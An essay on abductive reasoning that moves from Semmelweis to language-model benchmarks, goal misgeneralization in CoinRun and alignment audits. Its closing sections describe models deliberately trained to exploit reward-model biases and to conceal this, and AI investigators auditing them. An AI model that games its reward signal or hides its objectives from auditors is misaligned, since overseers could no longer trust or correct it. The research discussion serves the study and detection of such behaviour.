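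The story contains the elements of Hanson's logic of discovery. The anomaly is that two similar clinics in one hospital had very different death rates. The failed explanations and the odd facts narrow down the type of hypothesis worth looking for. If long labors are dangerous in one clinic and harmless in the other, and women who arrive after giving birth are safer, the cause is probably something that happens to women during labor in the first clinic. Kolletschka's body supplied the pattern, because it had the same internal changes as the women's bodies and everyone knew how his infection had got in.

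This gives a much better account of why Kolletschka's death mattered. Semmelweis was struck by the likeness between a man with a cut and women who had just given birth. Lipton's first filter works by contrasts, and the death gave Semmelweis no direct evidence about the difference between the clinics. The new hypothesis, that people carried the cause on their hands, was also of a different type from most of the old ones, which attributed the fever to conditions in the building or the air.

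Paavola also thinks loveliness is more useful here than in IBE. It is a good guide to which ideas to pursue, though it doesn't guarantee that they are true. This fits Semmelweis's situation in the spring of 1847 well. Before the washing began, he had no trial to support his hypothesis, but it already explained so much that it was clearly worth trying.

The clues were not enough by themselves, though. Semmelweis apparently had most of them before he went to Venice, but he also needed an accident in someone else's autopsy. Paavola's description of candidates arriving one at a time also fits the delivery position and the cadaveric matter better than it fits the explanations Semmelweis inherited. He did not have to come up with the atmospheric theory or overcrowding, because his colleagues already believed in them, and he spent much of his book arguing against such rivals.

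### Forming, testing and accepting

The two accounts divide the episode between them fairly neatly:

| Episode | What happened to the hypothesis | Lipton's filters | Paavola's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, overcrowding | Others had formed it; Semmelweis rejected it | Explain the rejection | Uses the failure to narrow the search |
| Delivery position | Semmelweis formed it, tested it and rejected it | Explain the test and, in part, the idea | Explains the idea and why he moved on |
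| Street births, long labors | He had none yet | Have no role for these facts until there is a hypothesis | Treats them as clues |
| Kolletschka's death | He formed the hypothesis of cadaveric matter | Leave this out | Explains how the idea could arise |
| Handwashing begins | He put the hypothesis to the test | Explain why this was a good test | Explains why the idea was worth trying |
| Deaths fall | He accepted it | Explain why he was entitled to | Ends here, with little on the grounds for belief |

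The middle column includes almost no decisions about which hypothesis to test first. Semmelweis never clearly had several untested hypotheses to choose from. He tried the delivery position when it seemed to be the only material difference, and handwashing when he had a single new idea. The case therefore gives little support to the pursuit reading, and the ranking phase of the unified reading hardly occurs in it. Peirce's concern with cost still applies, since both tests were cheap and quick.

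It is also hard to say exactly when Semmelweis went from testing his hypothesis to believing it. Washing was a treatment as well as a test. With nearly one woman in five dying that April, a doctor who gave the hypothesis only one chance in five would still have had good reason to order washing, so the order does not show that he had already accepted the explanation. He later wrote that he had "assumed" the cause, removed it, seen the deaths fall, and therefore concluded that he had been right, but this does not settle when he came to believe it either.

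### What a later account can't prove

Nearly everything we know about how Semmelweis got his idea comes from Semmelweis, whose book appeared fourteen years after the discovery. He arranged the book as an argument, with the rejected explanations near the beginning, and at least part of it can't follow the order in which he thought of things. The tables on overcrowding use figures up to May 1847, so he must have completed them after he had thought of cadaveric matter and started the washing. He may have made the same comparison earlier with fewer months of figures, but the book doesn't establish that.

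The clues raise a similar problem. The street births may have puzzled Semmelweis for months and steered him toward the right kind of hypothesis, as Paavola's account requires. Or he may have noticed them in passing and seen their importance only after he had a hypothesis that explained them. He never separated the death figures for these women from the rest, because he didn't think it important, which is a little surprising if the street births were one of his main clues.

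Mohammadian, who retells Lipton's version, also warns, citing Dana Tulodziecki's 2013 study of the historical record, that Semmelweis reasoned less perfectly than philosophers' tidied accounts suggest, and that at several stages he ignored explanations available to him. In Scholl's reconstruction, Semmelweis uses methods like those John Stuart Mill described in 1843 for finding causes. Hempel, Lipton, Paavola and Scholl thus attribute four different methods to Semmelweis. All four fit the same few months of work reasonably well, so a good fit is weak evidence that he followed any one of them.

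Paavola's reconstruction still supports the more modest claim that Semmelweis had reasons available that could have led him to suspect the doctors' hands. This is enough to answer anyone who thinks that a new hypothesis can only come from a lucky guess. To find out whether those reasons actually led him there, a historian would need a record that Semmelweis made at the time, before he knew which of his ideas would work.

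## Language models: choosing an explanation and writing one

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers can give it a list of explanations to choose from, or ask it to write one without a list. Historians can't go back to 1847 and test whether Semmelweis would have picked the right explanation from a list. Researchers call both choosing and writing an explanation abduction, but they have mostly treated them as separate tasks.

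### One shopping trip, two tasks

Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning*, built both tasks, choosing an explanation and writing one, from the same collection of about 20,000 short stories. They defined abduction as inference to the most plausible explanation, which is close to inference to the best explanation (IBE), but also quoted Peirce's remark that only abduction introduces new ideas.

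Each item gives the beginning and the end of a story. In one of their examples, Carl goes to a store, desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and leaves very frustrated. In the choosing task, the model also gets two hypotheses about what happened in between. Either the cashier was rude, or the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. It has to pick the hypothesis that is more probable given both observations. Bayes' rule breaks this probability into two factors, where h is the hypothesis and O1 and O2 are the observations:

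P(h | O1, O2) ∝ P(O2 | h, O1) × P(h | O1)

The last factor is how likely the hypothesis is given why Carl went to the store, and the factor before it is how likely his frustration is given both that reason and the hypothesis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rude cashier and a lack of flour tortillas are equally likely on any trip. A rude cashier frustrates half of all shoppers, but a lack of flour tortillas frustrates only one in a hundred, since few people came for them. A program that considers the two observations separately will therefore choose the cashier. But nine in ten shoppers as desperate for flour tortillas as Carl would be frustrated without them, so the lack of tortillas is the better explanation.

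In the writing task, the model sees only the two observations and has to write the hypothesis itself. An acceptable hypothesis could be that the store had only corn tortillas or that Carl had left his wallet at home. People then judged whether the hypothesis explained the observations.

The formal goal of both tasks is to find the hypothesis with the highest probability given the observations. The choosing task fits the justificatory reading of abduction because the candidates are supplied, while the writing task fits the generative reading because the model has to produce them. Neither task fits the pursuit reading, because neither depends on what it would take to find out whether the cashier was rude.

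Bhagavatula and colleagues offered only two hypotheses per story because the number of possible ones is "massive in any given situation". Peirce's physicist also faced too many possible hypotheses. In the choosing task, the people who wrote the hypotheses had already narrowed the possibilities to two for the model.

The best model of the time chose the correct explanation in 68.9 percent of cases, compared with 91.4 percent for people. In the writing task, judges accepted 45 percent of the best model's explanations and 96 percent of those that people wrote.

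### How new does a hypothesis have to be?

A program that picks one of Carl's two hypotheses doesn't generate a hypothesis. A program can generate more by combining supplied terms, as in logic-based abduction, where a programmer writes background rules and declares which statements may serve as hypotheses. The program then searches for a combination of these statements that, together with the rules, would entail the observation.

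*AGM-like Paraconsistent Partial Meet Abductive Expansion Operation* (Eliano, 2026) belongs to this tradition. Eliano says that Peirce's abduction has both a creative and a selective aspect, but in his formal system the agent's beliefs, the surprising fact and its explanation are all sentences of one language, fixed at the start. A fact that sets off abduction is a "novelty" if the agent's beliefs imply neither the fact nor its negation, and an "anomaly" if they imply its negation. The flashing oven clock is an anomaly for someone whose beliefs imply that it is still keeping time. Eliano's operation adds hypotheses to the agent's beliefs, but he leaves it to other methods to construct those hypotheses.

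Even with fixed terms, a program can find explanations that nobody had written down. Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, describes programs that explain the predictions of machine-learning models. In this field, an "abductive explanation" is a smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction. Suppose a bank's model considers twenty features of each applicant and refuses someone a loan. From more than a million possible sets of features, the program might find that a low income and two missed payments guarantee a refusal whatever the other eighteen features are. But its explanation cannot include anything the bank did not record. Iser describes IBE as working with a fixed set of hypotheses, and considers Hintikka's view of abduction closer to Peirce's.

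Some explanations need a new concept. Leverrier used a familiar one when he explained the orbit of Uranus by an eighth planet. He later tried the same approach with Mercury and proposed a planet closer to the sun, but there was no such planet. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 by treating gravity as the curvature of spacetime, an idea nobody could have reached just by proposing different arrangements of planets.

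The line between combining old terms and introducing a new concept is blurry, especially for Peirce, who thought that new conceptions rearrange familiar material. Where the line falls depends on how much the available terms can express. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of words and parts of words, but that alone doesn't prevent it from introducing new concepts, since people often define new concepts in old words.

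Magnani distinguishes selective abduction, which draws on known hypotheses, from creative abduction, which produces new ones. His standard example of selective abduction is medical diagnosis. This differs from the choosing task because a doctor who thinks of a known disease has usually not been given a list, and she still has to form the hypothesis that this patient has it. Selective abduction can therefore include what the generative reading calls forming a hypothesis.

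Schurz also separates selective from creative abduction, and he regards abduction as a search strategy that leads an inquirer to the most promising conjecture. He calls this strategy a "probabilistic elimination technique" in the case of a walker who sees sandal prints on a beach. Aizawa doubts that the walker unconsciously scans millions of scenarios, and he asks why there should be millions rather than dozens or billions. In a companion chapter, *Lipton and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Aizawa cites Lipton's admission that scientists can argue for a hypothesis from its explanatory power when no alternatives are available.

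Language models show that a search can avoid absurd hypotheses without examining them. A model given the beginning of a sentence about what made the prints assigns a probability to each possible next word. "A person" will be far more probable than "a cow in sandals", so the cow will rarely come up, even though the model never writes out that hypothesis and rejects it. People may not think this way, but Schurz's walker could reach a sensible conjecture without scanning millions of scenarios.

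### Eleven models and nine datasets

Researchers disagree about how well language models perform abduction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to February 2026, cites one assessment that found abduction the easiest of the three kinds of reasoning for language models and another that found models struggled with it even when they were good at deduction. The survey attributes this conflict partly to different uses of the word "abduction", since some researchers test only how well models choose an explanation and others test only how well they write one.

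Salimi and colleagues propose defining abduction as a two-stage process. In hypothesis generation, the reasoner recalls or invents a set of candidates. In hypothesis selection, the reasoner looks for the best candidate, perhaps by its simplicity, consistency, predictive power and fit with background knowledge. This resembles the unified reading, but Salimi and colleagues took their definition from Lipton, and its second stage identifies the best explanation instead of deciding what to test first. Their criteria don't include the time, money or effort a test takes, so the definition doesn't cover someone who checks an unlikely explanation first because checking it is quick.

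Salimi and colleagues also tested eleven models on nine datasets. The models ranged from a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the results don't cover the stronger models that came out later in 2026. Three of the datasets have both a choosing and a writing task. ART is the collection by Bhagavatula and colleagues, e-CARE asks about everyday causes, and DDXPlus asks for a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and history. These are the best scores on each:

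| Dataset | Choosing | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 87.2% correct (people: 91.4%) | 94.0% valid answers |
| e-CARE | 88.0% correct (people: 92.0%) | 95.6% valid answers |
| DDXPlus | Right disease in the top three: 98.7% | Right disease in the top three: 63.0% |

Choosing an explanation was much harder when the clues were spread over a long story. The best model solved 42.9 percent of the mystery stories in the True Detective dataset, while people solved 47 percent on average and the best human solvers more than 80 percent. On the murder mysteries in another dataset, MuSR, the best model scored 68.0 percent and people scored 92.1 percent.

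The writing scores varied even more. The task in UNcommonsense is to explain unlikely outcomes, which makes it the closest of the nine datasets to Peirce's surprising fact. GPT-5.4's explanations beat improved versions of human-written ones in 61.5 percent of comparisons, and no other model exceeded 41 percent.

In two other datasets, AbductionRules and ProofWriter, the model must supply a missing statement that would make a conclusion follow from given rules. The best score was 99.6 percent on AbductionRules but only 21.5 percent on ProofWriter, so combining given terms is not always easier than writing freely about everyday life. Salimi and colleagues suspect that ProofWriter is hard partly because several different facts could fill the same gap.

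None of the nine datasets requires a new concept. The answers are everyday events, known diseases, culprits in a story or statements in a language the test already uses. A model could score perfectly on all of them without showing that it can introduce a new concept, as Einstein did in explaining Mercury's orbit.

### Why the scores are not on one scale

Bhagavatula and colleagues concluded that writing an explanation was much harder for models than choosing one. The scores of 45 percent for writing and 68.9 percent for choosing seem to support this, but a coin toss would choose correctly about half the time, and there is no comparable way to write a good explanation by luck. If a model either knows which hypothesis is right or guesses at random, it needs to know the answer in only about 38 percent of cases to score 68.9 percent. This correction is crude, but it puts the score for choosing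 below the score for writing.

The score for choosing an explanation also depends on the wrong answers. Bhagavatula and colleagues had people write these by changing up to five words of a good explanation, then filtered the pairs to keep those that were hard for the language model BERT to tell apart. This reduced BERT's accuracy from about 88 percent to the reported 68.9. A version of BERT given the two hypotheses without either observation still got 59.5 percent. It had no observations to explain, so it must have used differences between the hypotheses themselves.

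Models rank differently at writing explanations depending on how the explanations are judged. On ART, GPT-4o scored highest on all three measures of similarity to human-written explanations. But when a judge compared each model's explanation directly with a human-written one, GPT-5.4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B tied for first, each winning 71.3 percent of the time. Similarity measures are especially unfair to a hypothesis that is good because nobody else thought of it. Salimi and colleagues also used language models as judges for several of their measures, whereas Bhagavatula and colleagues used people. We therefore can't work out how much models have improved by comparing the 94 percent of answers rated valid on ART by Salimi and colleagues' method with the 45 percent from 2019.

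DDXPlus allows the fairest comparison, because both of its scores count how often the right disease is among the top three. Salimi and colleagues consider the drop from 98.7 to 63.0 percent their clearest evidence that generating is harder than selecting. Part of the drop may come from the strict matching of disease names, and they warn that some of their tests used only part of a dataset. Still, the models do much worse when they have to supply the candidates themselves, even though every disease is already known to medicine, which makes the task selective abduction in Magnani's terms.

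The writer of a multiple-choice test also makes sure that the right answer is on the list, so van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot cannot arise as it can in a real inquiry. Penzias and Wilson, for example, had no such list. A high score on the test shows how well a model chooses when the right answer is among the options.

### Does the output only look like abduction?

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models do not perform abduction. Training adjusts a model to predict the next piece of text. Much of the training text contains explanations that people reached by abduction, so the model learns what explanations look like and which causes usually go with which effects. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a fire, but according to Floridi and colleagues, the model only predicts the word "fire".

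Floridi and colleagues imagine someone asking a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, and adds that the battery is the most likely cause "based on your description", though the user has described nothing except the cold. They explain the phrase as a conversational habit learned from people, who often finish by naming the most likely cause. The example illustrates their point but is weak evidence for it, because they made up the model's answer.

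Their main argument also moves too quickly from how a model is trained to what it does. Training rewards correct predictions, but it doesn't determine how the model arrives at them. Working out who committed the crime may help a model predict the name in the last line of a detective story. Floridi and colleagues accept that models can recombine what they have learned in new ways, but call this statistical inference. They suggest that a model that outperforms people may have seen similar problems in training. That is often plausible, but someone would have to check each case. Salimi and colleagues also suspect that models can get the right answer without real abduction. They point out that researchers know very little about what happens inside a model when it generates or compares hypotheses, and without that knowledge neither side can settle the question.

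Peirce's account makes it harder to distinguish the model from the physicist. In his sense, a hypothesis can be a good guess even if no deliberate reasoning produced it. But he also required inference to be self-controlled, which is the basis of an old objection to the generative reading. Floridi and colleagues would say that a model fails this requirement because it lacks the means to check itself.

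The answer matters less to someone who needs hypotheses to test. The woman with the flashing oven clock can check a neighbor's suggestion without knowing how he thought of it. Floridi and colleagues largely agree, and recommend using a language model as an "abduction generator" that proposes hypotheses for people to evaluate. They cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 suggested several ways a crime might have happened. Investigators found some of them new and worth exploring, even if they turned out to be wrong.

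A model that favors explanations common in its training text will tend to miss a rare disease or an unusual combination of causes. Asking it for twenty more hypotheses may then produce twenty variations on the familiar ones. Floridi and colleagues also observe that models tend to offer an explanation even when a person would say she needs more information, which they call "over-abduction".

How much harm this does depends on how long testing takes. A driver with a voltmeter can check the battery in a minute, so she has good reason to do that first even if she ignores the model's claim that it is the most likely cause. If each test took a month, she would need a way to discard most of the model's suggestions before testing any, and the model's confident tone would not help her do that.

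## A game-playing agent: ranking a fixed list of candidate goals

One way to explain a trained program's unexpected behavior is to suppose that it is pursuing some goal, called a candidate goal. In a standard example, researchers trained a program to collect a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game, but the program ran past the coin.

### Past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game. The player's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles, some of which move. The coin is the only source of reward. The program that plays, called an agent, learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more frequent.

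In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this kind of failure "goal misgeneralization", where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

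The agent went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) later asked whether the original kind of agent responds to the coin at all. The agent they trained got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent. They thought the trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

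In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second program to decide when such an agent should ask for help. When this program worked from the image on the screen, it asked for help 11.4 percent of the time if there was a coin and never if there wasn't. When it worked from the agent's internal representation of the same scene, it asked 6.1 percent of the time with a coin and 13.4 percent without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If they are right, "get the coin" could not have been this agent's goal even in training, when it was constantly collecting coins.

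### Why training could not separate the goals

In the training levels, the coin, the end wall and the far right of the level were all in the same place. An agent pursuing any one of them would have made much the same moves and earned the same reward, so its behavior over 100,000 levels was no evidence for one goal over another, and more levels of the same kind would not have helped.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have long faced a similar problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns how to behave from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from observed behavior. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000 both to model how people and animals learn and to find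 reward functions from which machines could learn to behave well.

The problem has too many solutions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero for everything fits any behavior, since no action is then worse than any other. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a theorem that even knowing how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation determines the reward only up to a "potential", an amount that depends on the situation. Suppose the game also gave one point for stepping onto a ledge and took one away for stepping off it. These points cancel out on any route that gets onto the ledge and off again, so the best route to the coin stays the same, and nobody could detect the extra points by watching the agent play.

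The ledge payments don't affect what the agent does, but the difference between the coin and the wall does once someone moves the coin. Langosco and colleagues borrow a distinction from Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh between harmless changes to a reward function, such as doubling every number, and rival reward functions that would lead to different behavior in some situation nobody has observed. Researchers can test rivals of the second kind against each other by experiment if someone thinks of the right situation.

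Langosco and colleagues' moved-coin test counted against "get the coin", but its result was consistent with both "move right" and "move to the wall". To separate these two, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

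But the agent had a second component, called the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference to them. "Move right" therefore fits the agent's behavior better than it fits the critic's estimates. Later accounts often blur the two goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, gives the learned goal as "go to the end of the level", which predicts the same behavior as "move right" in any level with a solid wall.

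### A calculation with two goals, then three

Suppose an observer has never thought of the wall and lists only two candidate goals, "get the coin" and "move right". The numbers that follow are invented. She first gives each goal a probability of 0.5.

In test 1, the coin is in the middle of the level and the end wall is on the right. The agent passes the coin and runs right. She thinks there was a 0.1 chance of this if the agent was after the coin, since it might have missed the coin by accident, and a 0.9 chance if its goal was to move right. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's earlier probability by the probability it gave to what happened, and divides by the total:

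P(get the coin) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

That leaves 0.9 for "move right".

In test 2, the agent starts in the middle, with the end wall on the left and the coin on the right. It runs left. Both goals predicted that it would run right, so each gave this behavior a probability of only 0.1:

P(get the coin) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.1

After watching the agent run left, she is still 90 percent confident that its goal is to move right. Bayes' rule only compares the goals on her list with each other, so her probabilities don't change when both goals predict the agent's behavior equally badly. They would still be 0.1 and 0.9 if she watched the agent run left in a hundred more levels like this one.

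Suppose "reach the end wall" had been on the list from the start with a probability of 0.2, and the other two goals had 0.4 each. The end-wall goal predicted both runs well, so it gets a likelihood of 0.9 for each run.

| | Get the coin | Move right | Reach the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals: at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | not listed |
| After test 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | not listed |
| After test 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | not listed |
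| Three goals: at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After test 1 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| After test 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The same two runs now make the wall by far the most likely goal. (This invented agent differs from the real one, which ran straight through the permeable wall.) With the shorter list, the observer applied Bayes' rule correctly but became confident in a poor hypothesis, which is a small example of van Fraassen's "bad lot" problem.

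Her list also affects which tests she would think of running. Test 2 cannot separate "get the coin" from "move right", because both predict that the agent will go right. Anyone following Peirce's advice to economize would run it last or skip it. It is worth running only if she has thought of the wall or wants to check whether her list is any good.

### When no goal on the list fits

She would have good reason to check, because the agent had only a 0.1 chance of running left under each of the two goals on her list. But it would run left one time in ten even if one of those goals were correct, so a single run proves little. If the agent ran left in three such levels, and the runs were independent, the probability would be 0.001 under either goal. By then she should suspect that the right goal is missing from her list, although Bayes' rule would still give the two goals probabilities of 0.1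 and 0.9.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built this kind of warning into a robot arm that works out what a person wants from how she moves it. The robot has a list of possible goals, each with a cost for every path the arm could take, and it assumes that

P(path) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path)

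A large β means that the person sticks closely to her goal, and a β of zero means that she moves the arm at random. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with the goal. If β comes out low for every goal on the list, none of them explains the person's movements well, and the robot can stop and ask her.

In one simulation, a robot carrying a cup could consider three things: efficiency of movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. The demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not one of the three. The robot spread its probability roughly evenly over all the goals, at the lowest values of β. A robot without this check can learn the wrong behavior. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes the arm away because she wants it to keep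 its distance from her. The robot cannot represent that preference, so it detects that the arm's distance from the table has changed and learns to stay closer to the table.

The warning does not show what is missing. Just as a low β for all three goals did not identify the person's body, the agent's run to the left does not identify the end wall. The agent might be heading for the nearest wall of any kind, or it might have no goal that applies in such an unfamiliar level and be moving more or less at random.

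Langosco and colleagues test for that last possibility by comparing how probable a path is if the system is pursuing one of a set of goals with how probable it is if the system is only following fixed responses to what is in front of it. On a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path leading reliably to the goal's old location was goal-directed, but only 0.07 for a path that wandered until it hit on a memorized route. They could list every accessible square on the grid as a possible goal, but they acknowledge that defining a useful prior over objectives is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

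Bobu and colleagues warn that with a richer list of goals, the robot will more often find one that fits the person's movements fairly well and treat the remaining mismatch as noise. It would then take many more demonstrations to discover that the right goal is missing.

### Where a new goal gets its probability

When the observer adds a new goal, she also has to decide how probable it is. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues that updating by Bayes' rule is not enough for acquiring new hypotheses, though a larger Bayesian framework can accommodate them. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) relates Peirce's abduction to adding a model, which the statistician Dennis Lindley called "extending the conversation". That fits the generative reading, with Bayes' rule applied once someone has formed the hypothesis.

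In the example, the wall goal was on the list from the start with a probability of 0.2. An observer who thought of it only after test 2 would already know that it fit the results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the Bayesian framework does not specify how much to believe a hypothesis that someone made up to fit the data. If the observer cautiously gives the wall a starting probability of 0.02 and the others 0.49 each, the same two tests leave the wall at about 0.25 and "move right" at 0.68. One more run to the left would raise the wall to about 0.75. The starting probability matters a lot at first, but new tests can soon make up for a bad choice.

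The *Treatise*'s more radical solution is to start with a class that already contains every reasonable hypothesis. Each hypothesis H gets the probability 2^−K(H), where K(H) is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A hypothesis tailored to the data usually needs a long description, so it starts with a low probability. In theory no goal is missing from this list, but nobody can compute K in general, let alone go through the whole class, so the observer still has to think of the wall.

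Experiments on what agents tend to learn could help her decide which goals to list. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then gave each agent pairs of objects it had not had to choose between in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored the objects for each agent and used the scores to correctly predict which object it would reach more often in about 90 percent of held-back pairs.

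Features of the first object still attracted the agent after the second stage of training, even when the second object lacked them. An observer who listed only the goal from the latest stage could therefore miss an earlier goal that still affected the agent's behavior.

Brown and Young also found that shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in their own maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. An observer therefore has good reason to list both shapes and colors, but she can't tell from these findings which to favor for a new agent.

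Armstrong and colleagues went further and had a program propose the candidates. Their algorithm explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place, without reward, and produced two hypotheses about what the designers had been rewarding. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. An agent trained on the correct hypothesis got the coin in 71.7 percent of the test levels.

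This is progress on forming hypotheses, but the algorithm is proprietary and the paper explains little about how it arrives at them. The person's answer is also a single bit, so she can't say that both hypotheses are wrong.

### The Alignment Auditor

A language model's possible objectives are much harder to list than the goals of an agent in a maze. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with a continuous space of reward functions and infers a probability distribution over it. The paper presents this as a method for alignment audits, which are systematic investigations of whether a model pursues an objective its developers did not intend.

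Their method compares two versions of a model. In the main experiment, they trained an "expert" version of a baseline model to write less toxic text, basing the reward on toxicity scores from a separate program. They gave both versions the same prompts and collected pairs of answers. They then tried to recover the expert's objective from the pairs alone.

They represent each answer o by a long list of numbers, φ(o), taken from the language model's own internal representation of the text. A candidate objective is a list of weights, θ, one for each number, and the reward for an answer is the weighted sum:

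R(o) = θ · φ(o)

Every weight starts with a bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, so no feature initially counts for more than any other. For each pair, the probability that the expert's answer is better is σ(α × [R(expert's answer) − R(baseline's answer)]), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant. Bayes' rule then shifts probability toward weights that favor the expert's answers. Bou and colleagues did this in five rounds, starting each new round from the previous round's result.

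For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the average of the final distribution picked the expert's answer in 75 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model eight times larger reached 77 percent. On a second task, where the objective was helpfulness, both models reached about 73 percent.

The most convincing test trained the baseline model on the inferred objective. With the objective from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the objectives from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it had under the original toxicity score. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the method could also flag the resulting answers, because the inferred distribution was less certain about how to reward them. It flagged these answers much better than the toxicity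 score alone, which was hardly better than chance.

Bou and colleagues also stress that the distribution narrowed from round to round, which they describe as reducing the number of reward functions that could explain the behavior. The narrowing is weaker evidence than it seems, because each new pair of answers in this model either makes the estimate of a weight more precise or leaves its precision unchanged, whichever answer the expert gave. Apart from fitting errors, the distribution will therefore narrow even if no reward function in the space matches the real objective. They suggest that a widening distribution would indicate such a mismatch, but the model has almost no way of producing one. Similarly, the CoinRun observer kept her 0.9 after a test that both of her goals had failed.

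The researchers' choice of reward space excludes many objectives before anyone looks at the data. They acknowledge that a weighted sum over fixed features is restrictive for complex behavior, and that poor features can hide what a model is doing. Toxicity suits the method because one can usually judge from an answer alone whether it is toxic. They also knew to look for toxicity because they had trained the expert on it.

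The reward as they define it also depends only on the answer and not on the prompt. Suppose a model's objective is to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. "Yes, that's a great idea" should then get a high reward after some prompts and a low one after others, but every reward function in their space gives it the same score whatever the prompt. More pairs of answers would not reveal that objective. Somebody would first have to suspect that the prompt matters and build a space of reward functions that also depend on it.

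## Audits of models with planted objectives: where the candidate goals came from

Bou and colleagues planted the objective they were trying to recover, but in an auditing game one group of researchers gives a model a hidden objective and a second group, the auditors, has to identify it. The auditors start without a list of candidate goals, so the game tests whether they can come up with the right goal themselves.

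### Fifty-two biases and one objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They gave their model the objective of exploiting errors in reward models and trained it to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges, and it may favor things that people don't want.

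Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from a publicly available one and describe how Marks and colleagues planted the original's objective. The process began with invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring answers that recommend films, remind people to vote, put chocolate in recipes or write whole numbers with a decimal point. Marks and colleagues then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model act on these biases. One supposed bias, which concerned concealment, was that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behavior.

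Both groups left five biases out of this later training, but in the replication the model began to exploit those five more often too. That would be odd if it had only learned a separate habit for each of the other biases, so this is fairly good evidence that it learned something more general.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the original model and three of them detected its hidden objective. People who have learned the answer can't repeat the audit, so later researchers replaced them with AI systems. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI investigator repeat the same audit many times. It succeeded in only 13 percent of its runs and tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the figure to 42 percent, perhaps because different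 runs had fixated on different hypotheses.

### From Jane Austen to the reward model

Anthropic has published the full transcript of one AI investigator's audit. The transcript records each idea as it arose, and historians have no such record for Semmelweis. The investigator, a version of Claude, could question the model, search its training data and keep notes. Before asking the model anything, the investigator wrote in its notes that the model had intentional alignment issues and that its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

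The investigator then asked the model to describe itself, and the model ended up praising Jane Austen. When asked what it could help with, the model offered help and added a reminder to vote. It recommended films when asked about the weather, and answered "4.0" when asked for 2 + 2. At turn 31 the investigator proposed that a reward model had probably given high scores to answers with such additions, and that the model had learned to add them to get more reward.

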